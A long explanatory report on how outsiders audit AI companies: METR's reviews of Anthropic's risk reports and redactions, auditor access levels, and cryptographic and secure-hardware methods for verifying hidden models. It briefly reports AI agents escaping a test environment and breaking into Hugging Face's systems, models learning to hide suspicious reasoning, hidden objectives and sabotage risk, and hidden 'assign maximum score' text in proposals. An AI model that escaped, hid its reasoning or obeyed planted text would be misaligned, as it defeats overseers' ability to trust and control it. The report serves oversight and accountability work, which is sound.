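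By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). According to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in September 2026 that regulators had still not approved any. The procedure had therefore produced no studies based on internal data nearly a year after it opened.

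The Commission has enforced the rules on public data more actively. It accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and fined X in a decision that also covered other breaches. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Article 40 could help with errors like Facebook's, because researchers can ask for internal records as well as finished datasets. A team studying an election could request the dates of changes to the ranking system, or results from the company's own tests of new features. But the team has to know or guess that such records exist. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data for this purpose, but Weller called them superficial. A team that wants to compare platforms also has to apply separately for each one.

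In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines. The special duties that come with this status begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so researchers cannot use Article 40 to request internal data from OpenAI until about December 2026. They could then ask, for example, how often ChatGPT gave people wrong information about how to vote. Requests must concern a systemic risk in the EU, which would probably exclude most of the evidence AI developers hold about the safety of unreleased models.

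## Can an auditor vouch for evidence that the public may not read?

AI companies hold most of the evidence about how safe their models are, including test results for models they have not released. The public usually learns about it from the companies' own reports. Some companies now also give access to an auditor, someone outside the company who examines a system, or claims about it, against stated criteria. The auditor reads documents that the public may not read and publishes a conclusion. Readers then depend on the auditor's judgement as well as the company's honesty, and have little evidence with which to check either.

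METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. In 2026 METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The company then removed from the published result most of the evidence that the METR staff had found most informative.

### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor with query access, often called black-box access, can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a customer can. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights and its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Access to internal documents, such as training records, the company's own test results and incident logs, is separate from both. Auditors often have to interview staff to understand these documents.

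In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to do more than query a model. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may miss those that make the model misbehave. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, which works much better than guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to check for dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use. The company's documents can help the auditor decide where to look for problems. Casper and colleagues accept that wider access makes leaks more likely, but they think companies can limit the risk with contracts, restricted connections and secure premises.

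*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise that supports this view. A team with access to a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective in the model, while a team limited to queries did not. But because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell from the exercise which of them mattered.

Goyal and colleagues therefore varied three resources separately in their experiments: how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could send, and how much computing power it had. They measured computing power by the size of the probe, a small neural network that the auditor trains to analyse the results.

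| The auditor's task | Models examined | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Catch a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing the hidden layers, especially the early ones |
| Tell whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Seeing one hidden layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger probe |

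Chance is the main problem in an audit for unequal treatment. Suppose a lender's model approves about half of all applicants, and an auditor compares 50 men with 50 women. Even if the model treats both groups alike, their approval rates can easily differ by 10 percentage points. With 5,000 of each, chance will rarely produce a difference of more than 2 points. Seeing the model's hidden layers for the first 100 applicants would not make up for the smaller sample.

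Catching a dishonest developer is harder with queries alone, because a response taken from another input can look normal. The early hidden layers still carry much of the original input, which is probably why they helped most. The test on lies also included kinds of lie that were not in the probe's training data. More access did not always help with these, but a larger probe did.

Given these results, a company that refuses to show an auditor its model's hidden layers could offer more queries instead, at least in an audit for unequal treatment. But two of the three tasks used very small models. The researchers also knew the right answers, which a real auditor does not, and they did not test the value of documents. Some questions can't be answered by any number of queries. For example, the evidence of how much AI is speeding up a company's research is in the company's records and in what its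 staff can explain.

Auditors rarely choose what they can access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the investigation in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

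### Judging the redactions

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It argued that there was very little risk of the models sabotaging people's work in ways that would later contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the team received the full draft, the version with Anthropic's planned redactions, and a critique by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic asked the team to comment publicly on the redactions under four criteria:

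- scope: what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- balance: whether the redactions were a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- materiality: whether any removed passage mattered to a point on which METR disagreed with the report.

METR found the redactions small and reasonable. They covered details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how one model generation differs from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so METR could assure readers that nothing was missing from the unmarked parts.

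One group of redactions did affect METR's assessment. To judge whether Opus 4 was much more capable than earlier models, METR had relied partly on an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used to train it. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the removed material, and the public report now mentions that METR received the estimate. Readers still don't know the figure, and METR could not directly verify it.

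Anthropic also changed the report in response to the review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The total fell by 11, but Anthropic may have corrected more than that, because some of the issues in the final version were new.

The most useful correction began with a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide such reasoning rather than stop it. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. METR asked for details, which an outsider who had read only the public version could not have known to do. Anthropic then investigated further, found that the pressure might not have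 been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

But the correction depended on Anthropic looking through its own records and reporting an inconvenient answer. METR tried to reduce this dependence by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's replies to the checklist, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's, which is only slightly reassuring.

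METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low but published its disagreements, including its view that Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim without ever writing about it. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing.

### A conclusion the report did not support

In February 2026 Anthropic published another risk report. In one section, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

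Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR considered the survey too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing response as a negative. Suppose a company asks ten employees whether a model can do a colleague's job, and nine say no while the tenth leaves the question blank. Reporting "all ten said no" instead of "all nine who answered said no" seems like a small change, but the tenth employee may have been the one with doubts. A reader needed the raw answers to spot Anthropic's mistake, and with them could have done so in minutes.

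METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could make research much faster long before it could do all of it, and that this might be dangerous too.

Even so, METR accepted the conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with only the report to go on. But since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have badly misunderstood the review. METR published both the original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended starting with the original. Readers could therefore see what the company had got wrong before it fixed the text.

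The four criteria for redactions were of little use here. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted comments. Yet the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including the survey, internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. If a company never includes its evidence in a report, it has nothing to redact, and readers see no gaps in the text. In a different review two months earlier, METR (2026) could at least read five passages that Anthropic had removed from a report on sabotage.

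### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next assessment went much further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. This took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

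The evaluators wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The published part of their answer relies heavily on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. They estimated that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When the evaluators included models from all developers, they got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies'.

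Overall, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up but were quite unsure of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the range and the limit to well-specified tasks.

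"Well-specified" matters because a computer can grade well-specified tasks, and a model that gets better at them may not be getting better at deciding which experiment to run next. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may also still have to wait a week for it to finish.

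Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on the scores Anthropic gave them, so an error in those scores would have carried over into their estimate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

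In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that its case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together, so the redacted evidence may not all support the same conclusion. The redacted material included an analysis of bottlenecks, which might have helped readers judge whether the acceleration could continue.

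### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same access allowed METR to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

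METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public claim of "less than two" was therefore true on this indicator by 0.03, but different methods of analysis can shift estimates in this field by far more than that. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI speeding up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. She had not been on the team inside the company, but she concluded from its published report and Anthropic's policy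 that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz).

None of the four criteria from 2025 would have caught this problem on its own. A reader might know that Anthropic had removed passages from the public report, but could hardly have guessed that the private report hedged this sentence. An auditor has to compare the two versions and be free to report the difference. METR compared them and reported the difference, though the public waited about three months to hear of it.

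### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company would rather give an auditor deep access than publish everything. Some information about its safety work could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. The company hopes to narrow the gap between what evaluators know and what it knows by letting them see this information and publish reasoned conclusions.

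For the November assessment, Anthropic said that it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. If very fast AI progress is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up would add to the danger. But Anthropic also benefits commercially when its rivals don't learn its methods, so outsiders can't tell which passages it would have removed for safety alone.

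The reason for withholding the material is also weaker against confidential disclosure than against publication. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. She does not discuss whether members or an expert adviser could read the material in a secure room and take nothing away. Anthropic might reasonably worry that politicians would leak the material, but it had trusted METR's staff with it, and courts regularly let opposing experts read a company's secrets under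 a protective order.

According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them. In 2025 METR had called the company's redactions a reasonable balance, but this time it told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Who controls the evaluator's text

Anthropic's power over METR's publications has varied from job to job. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September, and Anthropic could edit the text. The following month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have blocked the review's publication.

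| Published | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The full draft report, written answers, internal evidence and interviews | Review it under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| 1 September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of queries | Review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
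| 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report only | Veto it or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes by METR after feedback |
| 5 November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted most heavily when METR had seen the most material. This is partly expected, since an auditor who sees more secrets has more to leave out. The public's evidence therefore did not improve as much as the auditor's access. Anthropic did not use its veto, and METR writes that none of its conclusions changed during the company's review. A veto can still influence an author who knows about it, and outsiders cannot measure that influence.

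METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. A statement like this reveals no company secrets and helps readers judge how much to worry about the gaps.

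METR also restricts what its staff may say. Its confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels, and staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames. Except in official communications, they must use only public information when they comment on AI companies. Companies would probably not share their secrets without such rules. But the rules can also keep staff from explaining the limits of a review, as protective orders did to Nathaniel Adams after his reviews of STRmix. METR largely avoided this problem by insisting on its right to disclose when redactions mattered.

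### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that a bank supervisor works for the state and has legal powers, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

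Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Part of its funding came from a $10 million grant through a programme at the RAND Corporation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

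The objection about size is easier to assess. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a few of them evaluate models. Anthropic has thousands of staff. Half a person-year of work was enough to study one question about Anthropic's research, but would not be enough to watch the whole company continuously.

Anthropic's own standards answer part of the criticism. In October the company wrote that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also named other evaluators it was working with, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so METR need not be the only outsider. METR's record is a better answer, because an organisation that wanted only to please the company it was evaluating would have left out two of METR's findings. In May METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not support Anthropic's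 conclusion, and in November it revealed that the company's private report was less confident than its public one.

But a record of candour doesn't give METR any authority. It can't demand a document, question an employee who declines to talk, or stay after Anthropic asks it to leave. It also can't show what it would have found in documents it never saw. In the Facebook election study, Michael Wagner called this kind of position "independence by permission".

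### What financial auditors have

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety.

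AAL-1 corresponds to the best audits at the time of writing, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for developers of advanced AI. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Doing so would probably require new technology, such as hardware that can attest which computation it ran.

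The METR review of October 2025 seems to fit AAL-1. The assessment of November 2026 had the kind of access that AAL-2 calls for, but it covered one question and took Anthropic's test scores largely as given. A published level would have made this clear to readers who don't study the method. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so the paper is partly a proposal by auditors for how others should regard their work. Its proposals would also bind them to stricter rules than they follow now, such as waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing jobs.

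Financial audit is an obvious model, because company accounts also summarise records that the public never sees. The law requires a listed company to have its accounts audited, and the auditor may not own shares in the company. Auditors ask banks and customers to confirm balances directly instead of relying only on the company's word. If a company withholds too much evidence, its auditor can refuse to give an opinion, and American regulators do not accept a listed company's accounts without one.

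When Anthropic estimated its effective compute in 2025, METR had no equivalent of the bank, because no outside party kept a separate record that METR could ask to see. A company that supplies computing power could confirm how many chips Anthropic rented, but not how well Anthropic used them.

American auditors also have a supervisor, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. It inspects auditors' working papers and can bar a firm from auditing listed companies. Its inspectors can therefore judge whether the evidence supports an auditor's opinion without publishing the client's secrets. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also suggest that an auditor's full report should go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, even if the public gets only a redacted version.

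Financial auditors can still get things wrong. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. METR has less reason to be lenient because it refuses payment. But accountants have detailed rules for measuring profit, while nobody has agreed rules for measuring how much AI speeds up research. Two honest auditors could therefore look at the same records and report speedups of 1.4 and 2.

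### Who could prove METR wrong?

Anthropic has all the evidence and says it broadly agrees with METR. Its agreement carries some weight because the finding was unflattering, but it does not serve as a challenge to the finding. An employee who disagreed could complain internally but would risk breaking a confidentiality agreement by publishing the data.

Outside researchers can contest the published evidence, for example by arguing that the index is a poor measure of research progress, or that the figure of 1.4 for all developers deserves more weight than the 1.9 for Anthropic. But METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence they haven't seen. If an outsider showed that the index overstated the acceleration, METR could truthfully reply that its conclusion did not depend on the index alone, and the outsider could not check whether the remaining evidence supported it.

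A second evaluator with the same access could do much more, provided it worked separately and did not see METR's conclusions first. It would need Anthropic's consent, though a legislature might not. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally oblige the company to hand over documents. Members of Congress would need technical advisers to understand the documents, and Anthropic would surely ask for conditions on who could read them.

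Whoever gets the records should first check Anthropic's data, because incomplete data could give METR a wrong answer even if its calculations were correct. A challenger could compare Anthropic's test scores with a second source, which is how the gap in Facebook's data was discovered. Once Anthropic releases a model for which METR saw only the scores, anyone can run the public tests on it and compare the results, as long as the released version is the one Anthropic tested.

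Other evidence will become less sensitive as rivals discover the same methods. METR and Anthropic could agree in advance on a date for publishing the redacted tables, and deposit a sealed, date-stamped copy with an archive until then. A critic in 2029 could then check whether the 2026 evidence supported the estimate, though too late to change any decision that had relied on it.

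## Can a computation be proved correct without revealing the model?

Anthropic could publish a short fingerprint of the redacted tables now, and anyone who saw the tables in 2029 could check that they were the same ones. If METR and Anthropic deposited the tables with an archive instead, a critic would have to trust the archive not to alter them. Related methods can show that a hidden model produced a particular output. Some depend on special chips, while others depend only on mathematics but have so far needed much more computing power.

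### Fixing a model without publishing it

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash.

The lender from the first example could publish a hash of its point table in January. If a refused applicant sues in June, the lender shows the judge the table, and the judge hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. If the two match, the table is the same one the lender had in January.

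A plain hash would not keep such a small table secret, however. A rival who guesses that each of the three weights is a whole number between −20 and 20 has only 41 × 41 × 41 = 68,921 possible tables to try, and a laptop can quickly hash them all and look for a match. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. The hash is then a commitment. It hides the table until the lender opens the commitment by revealing the table and the random number, and the lender can't substitute a different table when opening it.

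In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues gave the first full account of how to use commitments for automated decisions. They wanted people to be able to check that an organisation had chosen its rule before knowing whom it would affect, and had then applied it to everyone. They argued that publishing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. For a lottery, such as the one the United States holds for some visas, they also wanted the operator to fix the source of its random numbers in advance, so that it could not keep redrawing until it liked the winners.

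A commitment convinces anyone the lender opens it to, if they trust the hash function and the record of when the lender published it. They should also check that the lender did not publish several commitments in January and open the most convenient one. But a commitment does not show which table the lender's server used. A lender could commit to deducting 3 points per move while its server kept deducting 5.

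### A chip that reports what it is running

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the people who run the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes what the enclave has loaded, such as the program, the model's weights and the settings. This hash is called the measurement.

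Remote attestation lets someone far away check the measurement. She sends the machine a fresh random number, and the processor returns a report containing that number and the measurement, signed with a secret key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. She checks that the signature is genuine, that the measurement matches the approved one, and that the random number is hers. The last check prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

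Anyone who knows the approved measurement can rely on attestation without trusting the server's owner, but they still have to trust the manufacturer, the chip's built-in software and whoever runs the service that verifies the signatures.

### An appeal against a grant score

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to public agencies' use of a language model to help assess research proposals. The agency keeps the model and its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to score well. A human panel sees the model's scores and makes the final decision. The paper describes a design but does not report a trial of it.

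Suppose a biologist submits a 20-page proposal, the model gives it 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the panel turns it down. The design would have produced the following records by the time she appeals.

1. The agency records the hash of the PDF she submitted.
2. A cleaning program removes hidden text, comments and other invisible content, which could contain instructions to the model such as "assign maximum score". It lists anything suspicious and records the hash of the cleaned text.
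3. An enclave loads the model, the rubric and the prompt, and the processor measures them. An independent verifier compares the measurement with a manifest, a list of approved hashes that the agency signed and published when it adopted its policy.
4. The model reads the cleaned text and writes its scores and reasons. The enclave signs these together with all the hashes, the measurement and a timestamp from an outside service, using a key it created for that session.
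5. The agency adds the signed bundle to a log that reveals any later deletion or change.

The appeal board can then make five comparisons without seeing the model or the rubric.

| The board compares | With | A match rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of the submission | The biologist's PDF | The agency processed a different file |
| The hash of the cleaned text | The result of cleaning the PDF again | Somebody added or removed text before the model read it |
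| The measurement | The published manifest | The agency used another model, rubric or prompt |
| The signed output | The scores the panel saw | Somebody changed the scores afterwards |
| The timestamp | The date of the appeal | The agency produced the scores after she complained |

The second comparison takes the most work. The cleaning happens outside the enclave, so the board can't rely on the chip to verify it and needs the cleaning program as well as the PDF. The board should also read the cleaned text, because the program keeps only readable text and section headings. A result that the biologist showed only in a figure may be missing from the model's input even if all the hashes match.

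None of the five comparisons would detect an insider who ran the proposal through the model ten times and kept the lowest score, because a language model's answers vary and each run would produce a valid signature. The agency could fix the model's random numbers in advance, as Kroll and colleagues proposed for lotteries, or have the enclave number and log every run.

The agency also decides what goes into the manifest, its list of approved models. Bicakci sees this as a conflict of interest and would prefer that an independent body keep the manifest. That would stop the agency from quietly changing the list, but the approved models could still be bad.

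The most important limit is that "remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision". If the rubric favours a certain style of proposal, the board can establish only that the agency applied the same flawed rubric to everyone. The biologist may have a good case against her score even if all five comparisons match, but she would need other evidence, such as how the model scored similar proposals that experts had also rated. Because people made the final decision, the bundle proves what output the panel received from the model but not why the panel refused her.

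### Weaknesses in secure hardware

Researchers have repeatedly extracted information from enclaves or interfered with them. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list several types of weakness. Some processors leaked data from their internal buffers, and attackers have deliberately caused faults in others. An enclave can also leak information through side channels, such as how long a step takes or how much power it uses. Large models add to the problem because they run on many chips, and the timing of messages between the chips may reveal something about the model.

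Manufacturers have fixed many of these weaknesses, and Trask and colleagues think finding them made the technology more mature. But attestation depends on keeping the signing keys secret, because anyone who extracted a key could sign a report about a model that never ran. Bicakci thinks a government that knows a chip's design in detail might be able to forge reports even if ordinary attackers could not, and suggests using chips from several manufacturers for important decisions.

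The attestation of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This matters most when the organisation with a reason to cheat also owns the building that houses the chips. Using an outside hosting company would reduce that risk, unless the two colluded.

A newly discovered weakness can also cast doubt on old records. Suppose the board rejects the biologist's appeal in 2026, and two years later researchers show that someone with the right equipment could have copied the key from that type of chip all along. The signature on her bundle would still be valid, but the board could no longer rule out a forgery.

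### When the evaluator has secrets too

In the grant appeal, only the agency has secrets, but when an outside evaluator tests a closed model, both sides do. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines this problem using sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a mutual privacy problem if each side needs something the other wants to hide, so that P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty.

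The owner wants to protect the model's weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and often its architecture, training methods and safeguards. An evaluator may need access to some of these, or to a version of the model without safeguards. The evaluator may want to hide its test questions, because an owner who records them could train the next model on them. Some questions, such as those about hacking, could also help criminals.

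Evaluators have already had to hold back questions to keep them from a model's owner. ARC-AGI's evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of reasoning questions instead of the fully secret set, because OpenAI's servers would have received every question they asked. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing arrangements mostly protected the owner and rarely addressed the evaluator's needs.

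An enclave can protect both the model's owner and the evaluator. The owner sends in encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in encrypted questions. Both have approved the program that will run, and attestation shows them that the enclave is running it. Only the results they agreed to release come out.

OpenMined, which also built the software for the LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Trask and colleagues report that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and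 approving the program. The enclave slows an H100 by less than 5%, so the secure hardware adds little to the time an evaluation takes.

But nobody had a real secret to protect, and the researcher running the test could see the model's full architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a trial, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, that involved real secrets. AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the model's answers.

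According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), evaluators had previously relied on contracts and promises not to log their questions. The enclave gave them something they could check. However, it ran on Google's cloud service, so the company being tested controlled the machines. Enclaves are meant to be secure even against the operator, but an evaluator with very sensitive questions might still prefer another host.

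Protecting both sides' secrets can make the result harder to challenge. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 30 of 500 questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 94%, and its owner could not find out why without seeing the questions. To settle a dispute, someone both sides trust would have to read the questions, the answers and the key. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and a standard procedure for such disputes would be useful.

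### A proof that needs no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lender whose model uses only multiplication and addition can give a refused applicant a proof that the model's output was computed correctly, because zero-knowledge proofs can cover those operations.

For this purpose, the lender publishes a separate commitment to each weight, of the form C = gʷ × hʳ. Here w is the weight, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public. The lender calculates with remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it practically impossible to work out w from C. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the applicant, whose file lists an income of 46 thousand dollars, 40 months and 4 moves, can combine the three commitments herself:

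C₁⁴⁶ × C₂⁴⁰ × C₃⁴ = g^(46w₁ + 40w₂ + 4w₃) × h^(46r₁ + 40r₂ + 4r₃)

The lender then tells her the two exponents on the right-hand side. The first is her points, 112, and the second is a combination of the random numbers. She uses them to calculate that side and checks that it equals her own result. If it does, she knows that the committed weights give her 112 points on top of the starting 500, without learning that the weights are 2, 1 and −5.

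She should use the figures she knows to be right, not the ones in the lender's file. The check then fails for three of the four faults.

| Fault | Points from the committed weights and her own figures | Points the lender used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: her income is really $51,000 | 122 | 112 | Fails |
| Version: the lender committed to −3 per move but used −5 | 120 | 112 | Fails |
| Computation: the program counted 40 months instead of 49 | 121 | 112 | Fails |
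| Validity: moves do not predict default for people like her | 112 | 112 | Passes |

A failed check shows that something is wrong but not what. She has to rely only on the mathematics and on the lender having given everyone the same commitments. She does not otherwise have to trust the lender or a chip manufacturer. Anyone else who has the commitments and her figures can repeat the check.

The proof also can't hide what the scores reveal. Three applicants who pooled their files and scores would have three equations for the three weights and could usually solve them, whether or not the lender offered a proof.

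A language model's computation requires a more general kind of proof, because it involves billions of calculations and not all of them are sums. The provider records the whole computation, and the person checking it looks at a few random entries. If one entry in a million is wrong, looking at 100 of them will find the mistake only once in 10,000 attempts, so the provider has to encode the record so that a single mistake spoils at least half the entries. The chance of missing the mistake after checking 100 random entries is then at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

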